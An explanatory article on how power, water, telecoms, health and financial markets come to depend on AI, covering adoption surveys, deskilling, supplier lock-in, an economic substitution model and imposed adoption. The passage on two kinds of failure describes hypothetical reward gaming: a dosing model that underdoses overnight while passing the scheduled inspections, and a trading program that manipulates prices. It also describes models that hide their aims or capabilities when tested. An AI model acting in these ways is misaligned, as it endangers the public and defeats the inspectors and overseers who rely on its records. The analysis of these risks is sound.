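# Economic dependence of critical infrastructure and markets on AI, and the instability caused by forced integration

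## What it means for infrastructure and markets to depend on AI

Operators of power grids, water plants, telephone networks, hospitals, banks and stock exchanges use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot faults, adjust equipment and place trades. Some could switch it off tomorrow with little trouble. Others depend on it because they have let go the staff and retired the older controls that once did the same work, and without AI they could not provide an acceptable service, or any service at all. This dependence can build up gradually without anyone deciding on it.

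Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that US infrastructure is coming to depend on AI. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and protecting communications networks, and that as it displaces human labour, people will have fewer chances to step in or reverse course. AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecoms lines. Their comparison between sectors is less convincing. They contrast a failed model at a bank, which might produce an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. But banks also run payments, and trading firms supply the prices at which other people buy and sell, so a fault in finance can also do widespread harm.

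### Critical infrastructure and the AI inside it

*Critical infrastructures protection*, a section of the U.S. Code that Congress enacted in 2001, defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress named financial services alongside energy, water, telecommunications and transport. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, this definition focused on identifying and protecting particular systems and assets.

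A European Union directive on the resilience of critical entities instead defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or any part of one, that an essential service needs. An essential service is one "crucial for the maintenance of vital societal functions", economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. Read literally, this definition can include an AI model. If a water company cannot deliver safe water without the model, the model is part of a system that an essential service needs. The American definition also covers virtual assets, but only those whose loss would matter nationally. The United States has not formally designated the AI industry as a whole as a critical sector, and ARI's policy paper *The Invisible Backbone* urges the President to do so.

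Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and grid switches. NIST's *operational technology* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists industrial control systems and building automation among its examples. Engineers commonly picture these systems in layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom, local controllers above them, supervisory systems that staff watch on screens above those, and the office network at the top. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies, predictive models typically work in the lower layers, close to the equipment, and large language models, which generate text, typically work in the office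 layers.

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that developers use to build many different products. A bank's customer chatbot and a utility's maintenance assistant may therefore run on the same model, and neither company would have much reason to notice.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or changing settings, rather than only giving answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI mainly by their direct effect on their surroundings and the systems they connect to.

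In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns to repeat the actions that earned more. If a developer uses profit as the reward for a trading program, the program will learn whatever behavior raised profit during training. Legal limits constrain the program only as far as the developer has built them into the reward or into separate controls.

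### Use, reliance and dependence

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2024 workshop report that infrastructure providers had for years used AI tools for prediction and for detecting unusual activity. Knowing that a control room uses AI is therefore not enough to judge how much trouble losing it would cause.

An operator *uses* AI when the AI contributes to the work but losing it would barely disrupt that work. For example, a grid company might forecast tomorrow's demand with a model while its engineers make their own forecast. If the model fails, the company can still use the engineers' forecast.

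An operator *relies* on AI once it has arranged its staffing, schedules or safety margins on the assumption that the AI will be available. If it then loses the AI, people work overtime, costs rise and some jobs are delayed, but customers still get acceptable service.

Let L be the lowest acceptable level of service and T a stated length of time. An operator *depends* on AI for a period of length T if, after the AI is switched off, its service would drop below L at any point before T has passed.

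The question can't be answered without both quantities, since almost any plant can manage for five minutes. US law describes both only in general terms. Congress made it national policy that disruptions to critical infrastructure be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and minimally harmful. Someone still has to decide, for each service, how brief a disruption must be and what counts as manageable.

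Suppose a plant treats river water for a town. It adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so filters can catch it, and then chlorine to kill germs. The right dose changes with the river, and after heavy rain the muddy water may need much more coagulant. A model uses sensor readings of flow, cloudiness, acidity and temperature to reset the dosing pumps every few minutes, until one night it stops working.

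Suppose the operator on shift learned to dose by hand before the model arrived and still practises every month. Without the model, she fixes the pumps at a safe setting, adds a different dose to each of several beakers of river water, stirs them and sees which clears best. She then sets the pumps to that dose and repeats the test as the river changes. The plant uses more chemical than it would with the model, and the company pays for extra shifts, but the water stays within legal limits. If she has enough colleagues to keep this up for two weeks, the plant relies on the model but does not depend on it over that period.

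In the other version, the company left her post empty three years ago because the model was doing the job well, and one technician now watches five plants remotely. When the model stops, the pumps hold their last setting. On a dry night that may be good enough, and a drill held then would be reassuring. When storm water comes down the river, the dose is soon wrong, and the company must either send out badly treated water or shut the plant and draw on its storage tanks. If the tanks hold twelve hours' supply, the plant passes the test for a twelve-hour outage but not for one that lasts a day.

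The model, pumps and river are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell the plants apart by inspecting the model alone. This is a problem for rules that classify AI by size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" associated with systemic risk, the risk of breakdown across a whole system, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that such a threshold may miss smaller AI systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure, while catching very large models that society has hardly integrated. The dosing model would be a good example of a system the threshold could miss, because it could be tiny.

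How much control an AI has does not determine whether a water plant depends on it. A model that only recommends a dose can still create dependence if nobody on site could work one out unaided. The plant may not depend on a model that drives the pumps directly if a simple controller that doses in proportion to the flow can take over and keep the water safe. With direct control, problems can also escalate before operators become aware of them, a separate danger that CISA singles out.

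The hand-dosing operator and the simple controller are both fallbacks, meaning tested ways to keep the service running without the AI. Testing matters because a written procedure doesn't help if the people on shift have forgotten how to follow it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they would need during an outage, and that operators may miss safety-critical information because the AI missed it. It lists both problems under "AI dependency", a looser sense of the word than the one in the test, since it describes the habits of staff rather than the state of the service. But as skills fade, a plant can go from relying on AI to depending on it with no change to its equipment.

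### Orders, market makers and liquidity

The test also applies to markets, once we specify the service a market provides. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity, either at the best available price or at no worse than a stated price. A market maker is a firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell. It might offer to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, earning the two-cent gap for taking the risk that the price moves against it.

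Market makers help supply liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. In a liquid market, an investor can buy 10,000 shares at very close to $10 each, while in an illiquid market the same order uses up the cheapest offers and the last shares might cost $10.40. Pension funds, companies and banks rely on liquidity when they need to raise cash or shed a risk the same day.

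If a market maker uses an AI system to price several thousand stocks at once and the system is switched off, the firm has to withdraw its offers or leave stale ones standing, which faster traders will exploit within moments. Nobody can update thousands of prices by hand every second, so the firm has almost no human fallback of the kind the water plant has. A simpler pricing program with a wider gap between its buying and selling prices might work as a fallback, and a firm without one fails the test. The market may not fail, because rival market makers may take the firm's place, provided the same fault has not stopped them too. The stated time is also shorter, at minutes or less on an exchange compared with days at the water plant.

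Market manipulation is trading or messaging that creates a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. For example, a trader buys 50,000 shares of a small company at $2 each, then spreads a false rumour that a larger firm is about to take it over. Other people rush to buy, and the price climbs to $3. The trader sells everything at an average of $2.80 and makes $40,000. When people stop believing the rumour, the price falls back to $2 and the late buyers lose money. The trader's purchases and sales would look ordinary to anyone who had not seen the rumour. Manipulation can also consist of trades alone, which makes it even harder to distinguish from honest trading.

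### Adoption that someone else imposes

"Forced integration" here means that a government, owner, vendor or competitor dictates when or how an operator adopts AI. This matters for dependence because an outside deadline may make the operator switch over before it has trained staff and tested a fallback, which it could do first if it chose the date. The term is not settled, and it could also mean that the AI system itself is made to serve, whether or not it would choose to. That second sense raises questions about the standing of AI systems that the first does not.

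### Two kinds of failure

AI can also fail a service more simply, by stopping or making mistakes. The supplier's data centre loses power, an update introduces a fault, or the model meets conditions unlike those in its training and gives bad answers. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that this last weakness is especially serious for infrastructure, because AI that copes well with ordinary, statistically describable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises that exceed its training assumptions. The argument is based on how these systems are designed, not on accident counts. If it is right, the model is most likely to get the dose wrong during a storm, when the town most needs correct dosing.

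The other failure is for the AI to act against the public interest while appearing to comply with the rules. For example, the water company might train its dosing model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for saving chemicals and a penalty for each failed water sample. If inspectors always took their samples at nine in the morning, the model could earn a high reward by dosing properly for that sample and underdosing overnight, and every recorded sample would pass. Similarly, a trading program rewarded for profit could learn to manipulate prices through orders that each look lawful. Both could happen without any intent to deceive if the reward favors behavior that looks compliant.

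More capable AI systems may be able to tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Such models may understate their harmful capabilities or conceal aims that conflict with those of their developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives high priority to evaluations that still work on them, and describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Outside attackers can create a similar problem. ARI warns of compromised systems that seem to perform well while malicious code spreads beneath them.

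A fallback addresses the first failure fairly directly, because staff can see an outage or a string of bad readings and switch over. It does much less against concealed misconduct, since staff have no reason to switch off a system whose records all look clean. Even if someone becomes suspicious, the time they have to investigate depends on how long the company can run without the model. The company with the hand-dosing operator can turn its model off for two weeks and find out what it was doing, while the company with one technician for five plants has only twelve hours.

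## Where AI is in use and how use becomes hard to reverse

Surveys of AI in essential services mostly count how many organisations have adopted it. They seldom measure how long an operator could keep running without it, so they are weak evidence of dependence. Coverage is also uneven. Financial regulators send banks detailed questionnaires about AI, but there are hardly any figures for water companies.

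### Banks and trading firms

A widely repeated figure is that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI, meaning AI agents that work towards a goal through several steps. It comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms from October 2025 to January 2026. The 52% includes 29% that were still running pilots, and only 23% had gone further. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the 52% as "experimenting" with agents, which is fair. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* describes them as "already using" agents, which overstates their use, because the figure would count a bank that let six analysts try an agent for a month the same as a payments company that runs its back office on agents.

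The firms surveyed also volunteered and assessed themselves, and the centre acknowledges that keen adopters may have been more likely to reply. About 58% of the firms are based in emerging or developing economies, and 37% have fewer than 50 employees. Among fintechs, the younger technology-based firms, 57% had at least a pilot, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. The figure for traditional institutions is the better guide to the banks whose failure would do the most damage, but it combines firms of different sizes and may not reflect what the largest ones are doing.

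Firms use this AI mostly for back-office and support work. In the same survey, 79% of firms had AI at the pilot stage or beyond in process automation, 75% in software development and 74% in customer support, compared with 57% in fraud detection and 54% in judging credit risk. Software development was the most mature of these uses, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment.

Britain's regulators asked more directly what agents may do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in its series with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part, and 105 of them answered the full questionnaire, including the questions on agents. Of the 105, 80% had deployed agents. Most used them to support human decisions, but 46% let agents carry out actions within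 rules fixed in advance, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. These groups overlap because a firm can run several kinds of agent. Only 2%, or two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time.

An American survey seems to contradict this. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. That would be 58% of all firms, against 2% in Britain. Different samples could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The likelier explanation is that the surveys use the word "autonomy" differently. A bank that lets an agent reset passwords under fixed rules has given it some autonomy, and would be counted in the British survey's 46%.

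In the British series, the share of firms using any AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though the regulators warn that the samples differ. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 17% of AI uses relied on foundation models. In 2026, generative AI, which largely overlaps with foundation models, made up 56% of the AI systems firms reported.

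Firms have been much more cautious about using AI for trading itself. No more than 9% of the British firms surveyed had agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to within the coming year. The banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found traders confident of keeping their jobs for a while, because agents might act outside their instructions and because human relationships matter in the business. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but the survey of British firms supports it for now.

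Computer programs have sent most of the orders on large stock exchanges for more than a decade, and many of them use machine learning to predict the next small movement in price. In 2017 JPMorgan told the Financial Times that it was executing clients' orders for European shares with LOXM, a program it had trained by reinforcement learning. Clients chose what to buy, and LOXM split each order into pieces and timed them. A bank can therefore truthfully say that its AI doesn't decide trades even when a program sets the timing, size and price of every order that reaches the exchange. The Cambridge survey found "trading and portfolio intelligence" in use or on trial at 42% of traditional institutions and 40% of fintechs, but that label covers research tools as well as systems that send orders, so the survey doesn't show how many use AI to place orders.

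Banks may also find it hard to keep people checking what AI systems do. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' conference that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic", as Banking Exchange reports. Firms had already told the Bank that their usual checks were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). If an agent proposes 4,000 payments a day, one employee who has to approve them all in an eight-hour day has about seven seconds for each.

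### Power, water, telecoms, transport and hospitals

Outside finance, the evidence is mostly lists of uses. Sharma and Pursiainen name monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support, and in all of these a person can still decide what to do with the output. *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*, by the privacy-software nonprofit OpenMined, describes a wider range, from dashboards that help staff read control-system data to real-time load management and, recently, groups of agents that support decisions. OpenMined also reports that private companies make up 80% of the owners and operators of American critical infrastructure. This may partly explain the shortage of figures, since a private company has little to gain from publishing how its control room works.

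Electric utilities use AI to balance load and detect unusual behaviour on the grid, according to *AI in Critical Infrastructure* from HSToday, a homeland security news site. The US Energy Department uses it to look for weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). The department uses AI for advice, so losing it would not cause a power cut. Tesla's Autobidder software, by contrast, controls large batteries directly. It offers a battery's power for sale in the electricity market and charges or discharges the battery to match, without a person approving each bid. Nobody seems to have published the share of grid companies that let AI control equipment in this way.

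Water companies use models to forecast demand, find leaks and, at some treatment plants, set chemical doses. The same dosing model can often either advise staff or control the pumps directly, so even a good list of installed products would not show how many plants let the model control dosing. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and no survey of them is comparable to the one British regulators run on AI in finance.

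Telephone companies use AI to predict faults, steer traffic around congestion and put radio equipment into sleep mode at quiet hours to save electricity. Here the software commonly changes network settings itself, because a mobile network has far too many for engineers to adjust one by one. Equipment makers sometimes publish adoption figures, but they sell the products, and independent figures with a known sample are missing for telecoms as well.

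Transport uses both AI that advises people and AI that acts directly. HSToday describes systems that coordinate traffic flows and predict disruptions, which can leave a human controller in charge. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers through American cities. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm, and that a surge in these requests caused a backlog. The remote staffing was sized for ordinary days and could not keep up. There is no common figure for how much of road, rail and air traffic AI controls directly.

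Health care has better data, though they are ageing. The US health department's technology office, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), reported that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians in late 2024, 66% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% the year before. Most of this AI assists clinicians, for example by flagging patients who may be getting worse or drafting notes for a doctor to correct. A few products work more independently, such as IDx-DR, which US regulators authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images.

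An AI's advice can determine the outcome even when a person makes the final decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. The errors were planted for the experiment, and a good AI in a clinic would be wrong far less often. Even so, describing an AI as advisory does not show that a hospital's doctors would catch its mistakes.

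### Adoption ahead of safeguards

In the Carnegie study introduced in the previous section, Pendleton and colleagues conclude that AI adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against its risks. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s, a few at a time, and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes. They advise operators and governments to act before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that fixing problems or reversing course becomes "prohibitively costly".

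Two other sources agree about the speed. HSToday says that essential services used to plan and procure new technology, then test it, then integrate it gradually, and argues that competition and the promise of efficiency have upset that predictable order. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring the security of the systems that run their equipment. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring, so he has a commercial reason to think so. Neither source gives a figure for the gap, and the Carnegie diagnosis is also expert judgement.

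The available figures come from finance, and they partly support the diagnosis. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had company-wide policies or principles for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks, or periodic reviews of their systems. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 146 companies that sell AI to financial firms, and 66% said that clients went from purchase to full integration within six months. A third said three months or less. That is too little time for a bank to find out how an AI system performs in a recession.

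The same British firms have, however, mostly kept agents away from trades and payments. This caution limits the direct damage an agent can do, but it does little to keep the firms from becoming dependent on AI.

### How the way back closes

An operator that adopts AI can at first go back to its old methods within hours. A few years later, it may need months or be unable to afford going back at all. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependency, in which earlier choices narrow later ones, and integration into infrastructure among the mechanisms that make AI's environmental harms worse. The same mechanisms also affect the service the operator provides. Four changes usually make the use of AI hard to reverse. They overlap, but often happen in roughly the order below.

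**Staff lose the skill.** *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, describes how this happens. Designers automate a process because they think people are slow and unreliable, but they leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators then watch a screen for hours and have to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge explained that they will do this badly because manual skill fades without use and unused knowledge becomes slower to recall. They must also work out, in the middle of an emergency, what state the plant is in and what it is about to do, which they would already know if they had been controlling it themselves.

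Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of automated plants looked safer than it was, because the people supervising them had learned the job by hand and their successors would not have. So the better the automation, the more a company has to spend on training people it hardly ever needs, and managers will be tempted to cut that spending. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable*, which is about computer systems in general, presents a similar division of labour as progress, with software repairing the common failures and people stepping in "only when truly novel conditions arise". Bainbridge's argument suggests that those people would get too little practice to be ready when they are needed.

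The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

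The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop. The researchers did not assign patients at random to the periods before and after, and the centres went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been rushed. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI arrived. That could be because their attention had slipped too far for the AI to make up for it, but a change in the workload or the patients seems at least as likely. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill, and the researchers did not follow the doctors to see whether the skill came back.

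Research on pilots suggests that reliance on automation weakens the ability to track and diagnose a situation more than it weakens manual skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation removed. The pilots could still read the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next step of the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed. A simulator study of 16 people is not conclusive, but if the same pattern holds in control rooms, a water company's technician would still know how to turn a valve by hand but would struggle to work out which valve to turn and how far.

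New staff may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a test soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. One session with one library is weak evidence about skill over a career, but the random assignment makes this a better test of causation than the Polish study. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions named loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a leading risk, compared with 42% of regulators.

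**The company retires the old equipment.** A plant that has run on a model for three years may have a panel of manual controls that nobody has touched in that time. The panel needs inspection and spare parts, and its manufacturer may have stopped supporting it, so removing it looks sensible. British telephone companies have made a similar change, without AI, by replacing copper lines with digital ones. A traditional phone on a copper line took its power from the exchange and worked in a blackout, but a digital phone stops when the customer's router loses power, unless there is a backup battery. The new network is better on nearly every ordinary day, but it lacks a protection that customers rarely noticed, and engineers can't quickly restore that protection once they have dug up or abandoned the wires. Nobody appears to collect figures on how many operators have scrapped manual controls after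 adopting AI.

**Data and procedures become tied to one supplier.** The water company sends its sensor readings to the supplier in the supplier's format. Its engineers spend months correcting the model's early mistakes, and the corrections stay in the supplier's system. Managers rewrite the operating manual around the supplier's screens and alarms. The company might then refuse even a better model at half the price, because it would have to repeat all that work while running an unfamiliar system. The Cambridge survey found that 63% of finance firms ran internal workflows on foundation models built by outside companies. A company can be stuck with a supplier that nobody else uses, so this problem is separate from many firms choosing the same supplier.

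The clearest evidence that customers rarely switch provider comes from cloud computing, the rented data-centre capacity on which much AI runs. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers switch each year. The authority blamed technical barriers and the fees that providers charge for moving data out, though some customers are surely content to stay. AI models may be easier to swap than cloud services, particularly where a firm uses one through a standard interface and has built little around it.

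**Budgets come to depend on the savings.** Suppose the AI lets the water company cut eight posts. The company has money to spare in the first year, but by the third it has lowered its bills, or its regulator has lowered them on the grounds that an efficient company no longer needs those eight operators. To go back, the company would have to find unbudgeted money for eight salaries and for training the new operators. In the Cambridge survey, 13% of finance firms had seen job losses over the previous three years, an equal share had seen gains, and 24% expected a net reduction by 2030. Yet 55% of firms, and 76% of large ones, found it difficult to measure what AI was worth to them, so some may be cutting posts without knowing whether AI saves them money.

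The training manager, engineer, purchasing department and finance director each make a sensible choice within their own budget, and each choice makes the next easier to justify. For example, once the manual panel is gone, there is little point in paying for manual drills.

### Why losing a cheap input can cost so much

A finance director might object that the AI accounts for only 4% of the company's costs, so losing it can't be a disaster. A well-known result in economics seems to back her up. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, showed that in an efficient economy a small loss of productivity in one industry lowers total output by the size of the loss multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For a single company and one of its inputs, the same reasoning gives

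loss of output ≈ cost share × size of the shock.

AI's share of a company's costs is a poor guide to how much output the company would lose if it lost much of its AI. If AI makes up 4% of costs and the company loses half of it, an estimate based on cost share would put the fall in output at 0.04 × 50%, or 2%. This estimate relies on price, which reflects only what the last unit contributes, because a company buys each input until a little more would only just pay for itself. Earlier units can be worth much more. A hospital, for example, pays little for water and could easily manage with 1% less, but not with half.

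What matters is how easily other inputs can take the AI's place. Let L stand for everything else the company uses, such as staff and equipment, and A for the AI input. Let output be

Y = [(1 − a)L<sup>r</sup> + aA<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>, with r = (s − 1)/s.

Here a is AI's share of costs in normal times, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the company can swap one input for the other. If AI became 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, a company with s = 1 would cut its use of AI relative to those inputs by about 10%, while a company with s = 0.1 would cut it by only about 1%, because it has almost nothing to use instead. As a numerical example, we can set L, A and Y all to 1 in normal times, let a = 0.04, and then halve A.

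At s = 1, r is zero and the formula can't be used directly, but as s approaches 1 it becomes Y = L<sup>0.96</sup>A<sup>0.04</sup>. Halving A then multiplies output by 0.5<sup>0.04</sup> = 0.973, a fall of 2.7%, which is close to the 2% from Hulten's rule.

At s = 0.1, r is −9. The company still spends 4% on AI and still loses half of its AI. Halving A turns A<sup>r</sup> from 1 into 0.5<sup>−9</sup>, which is 512. The bracket becomes 0.96 + 0.04 × 512 = 21.44, and raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.711, so output falls by about 29%.

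The table gives the fall in output for several values of s and several sizes of loss.

| Ease of substitution (s) | AI input falls 10% | AI input falls 50% | AI input falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11.1% | 77.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 28.9% | 85.7% |

For a 10% loss, the four companies look nearly alike. Hulten's rule predicts a loss of 0.4%, and the worst-hit company loses only 0.7%. A manager who had seen only brief slowdowns could not tell from them whether she ran the company in the top row or the bottom row.

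The results differ because the AI's weight changes as it becomes scarce. A further 1% loss of A reduces output by a percentage equal to aA<sup>r</sup> divided by the whole bracket. In normal times that is 0.04%. In the company with s = 0.1, after half the AI has gone, it is 20.48/21.44, or 0.96%. The AI, normally a minor expense, is now the main limit on output, and staff who normally account for 96% of costs have little to do.

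*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends Hulten's theorem to whole economies in which such effects matter. Hulten's formula uses only each industry's share of sales, and the paper adds a second term for how that share changes after a shock to the industry. The change depends on how easily buyers can substitute, how industries supply one another, and how freely workers and equipment can move to where they have become scarce. When substitution is hard, the second term makes bad shocks worse and good ones less valuable. The paper estimates that these effects almost tripled the damage the 1970s oil shocks did to world output. Like AI in the example, oil was a small share of costs, but many users could not quickly do without it.

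Even with the second term, the prediction is too low for very large losses. For the company with s = 0.1, the term raises the predicted loss from under 3% to about 10%, but the full formula gives 29%.

The weak point of the exercise is s. Nobody has measured it well for AI in power, water or banking, and 0.1 is an illustration. The value of s also depends on what the operator has done. The water company's s is fairly high while it has an experienced worker on shift who can dose by hand in place of the model. If the company lets her go, scraps the manual panel and rewrites its procedures, it lowers s year after year, but AI's share of costs doesn't change and the decline won't appear in the company's accounts.

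Over months, a company can hire people, find another supplier or bring back simpler controls, so s is lowest in the first hours of an outage. A 29% loss that lasts one day is only 0.08% of a year's output, and a factory could probably make it up with a few weekend shifts. But a hospital can't postpone emergency care, and a trader who needs cash by the close of the market can't wait until the following week for a buyer.

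## Adoption that operators did not choose

The water company in the previous section gave up its fallback through a series of sensible decisions, and its managers could have stopped at any point. Many operators have less say over when they adopt AI. A government may set a target for adoption, or head office may order it. A supplier may add AI to a product the operator already needs, or a competitor may adopt AI first.

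### Targets, orders, bundles and rivals

The best-known government target is in China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These percentages cover devices as well as agents, so a phone with a built-in assistant might well count, and they don't measure the share of power stations or banks run by AI. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, points out that Beijing has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. The Council addressed the plan to provincial governments and ministries, so a Chinese water company would probably face pressure from local officials who want to report high adoption.

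The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends actions for federal agencies and does not bind private utilities. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) says the plan "directed" both federal agencies and infrastructure providers to integrate AI into their daily operations, which is too strong a word for the providers.

Orders inside an organisation can be much more specific. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a strategy that requires his department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also gave the military departments 30 days to name at least three priority projects each, the trade news site MeriTalk reports. In his memo, he tells commanders to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous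 than "imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment is how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people want from it.

Companies give similar orders. Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Some employers require staff to log a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, according to a Washington Post story relayed in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

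A supplier can impose AI by changing what it sells. In January 2025 Google stopped charging separately for its Gemini assistant in Workspace, an email and documents package that many organisations use. It included Gemini in the standard business plans and raised the price of one common plan from $12 to $14 per user a month. Administrators could switch features off, but their organisations still paid the higher price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over household subscriptions. It alleged that the company had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they must either pay more for a plan with its Copilot assistant or cancel, when a cheaper plan without it was available. Both cases concern office software, but a maker of control-room software could do the same to a utility, which would find it much harder to switch suppliers.

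Competition can push operators to adopt AI even when nobody orders them to. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025. Within about a month, China's three big telecoms companies and carmakers including Geely and BYD had announced that they were adopting DeepSeek's models. The telecoms companies are state-owned and may have been following a political signal. The carmakers more likely feared falling behind a rival, although their announcements can't prove it. HSToday argues that when operators install AI before they understand it, the reason is usually relentless pressure to modernise rather than negligence.

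### How ten firms can all lose

Competition can leave even careful firms worse off. Suppose ten firms each gain £3 million a year by adopting the same AI system. Each adoption also adds an expected loss of £0.5 million a year to all ten firms, including those that have not adopted, because one more user makes a shared breakdown more likely or more damaging.

Each of the ten firms gains 3 by adopting and bears only 0.5 of the damage its adoption causes, so it adopts. The remaining 4.5 falls on the other nine firms. Since all ten adopt for the same reason, each ends up with 3 − (10 × 0.5) = −2.

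| Firms that have adopted | Result for each adopter | Result for each non-adopter | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
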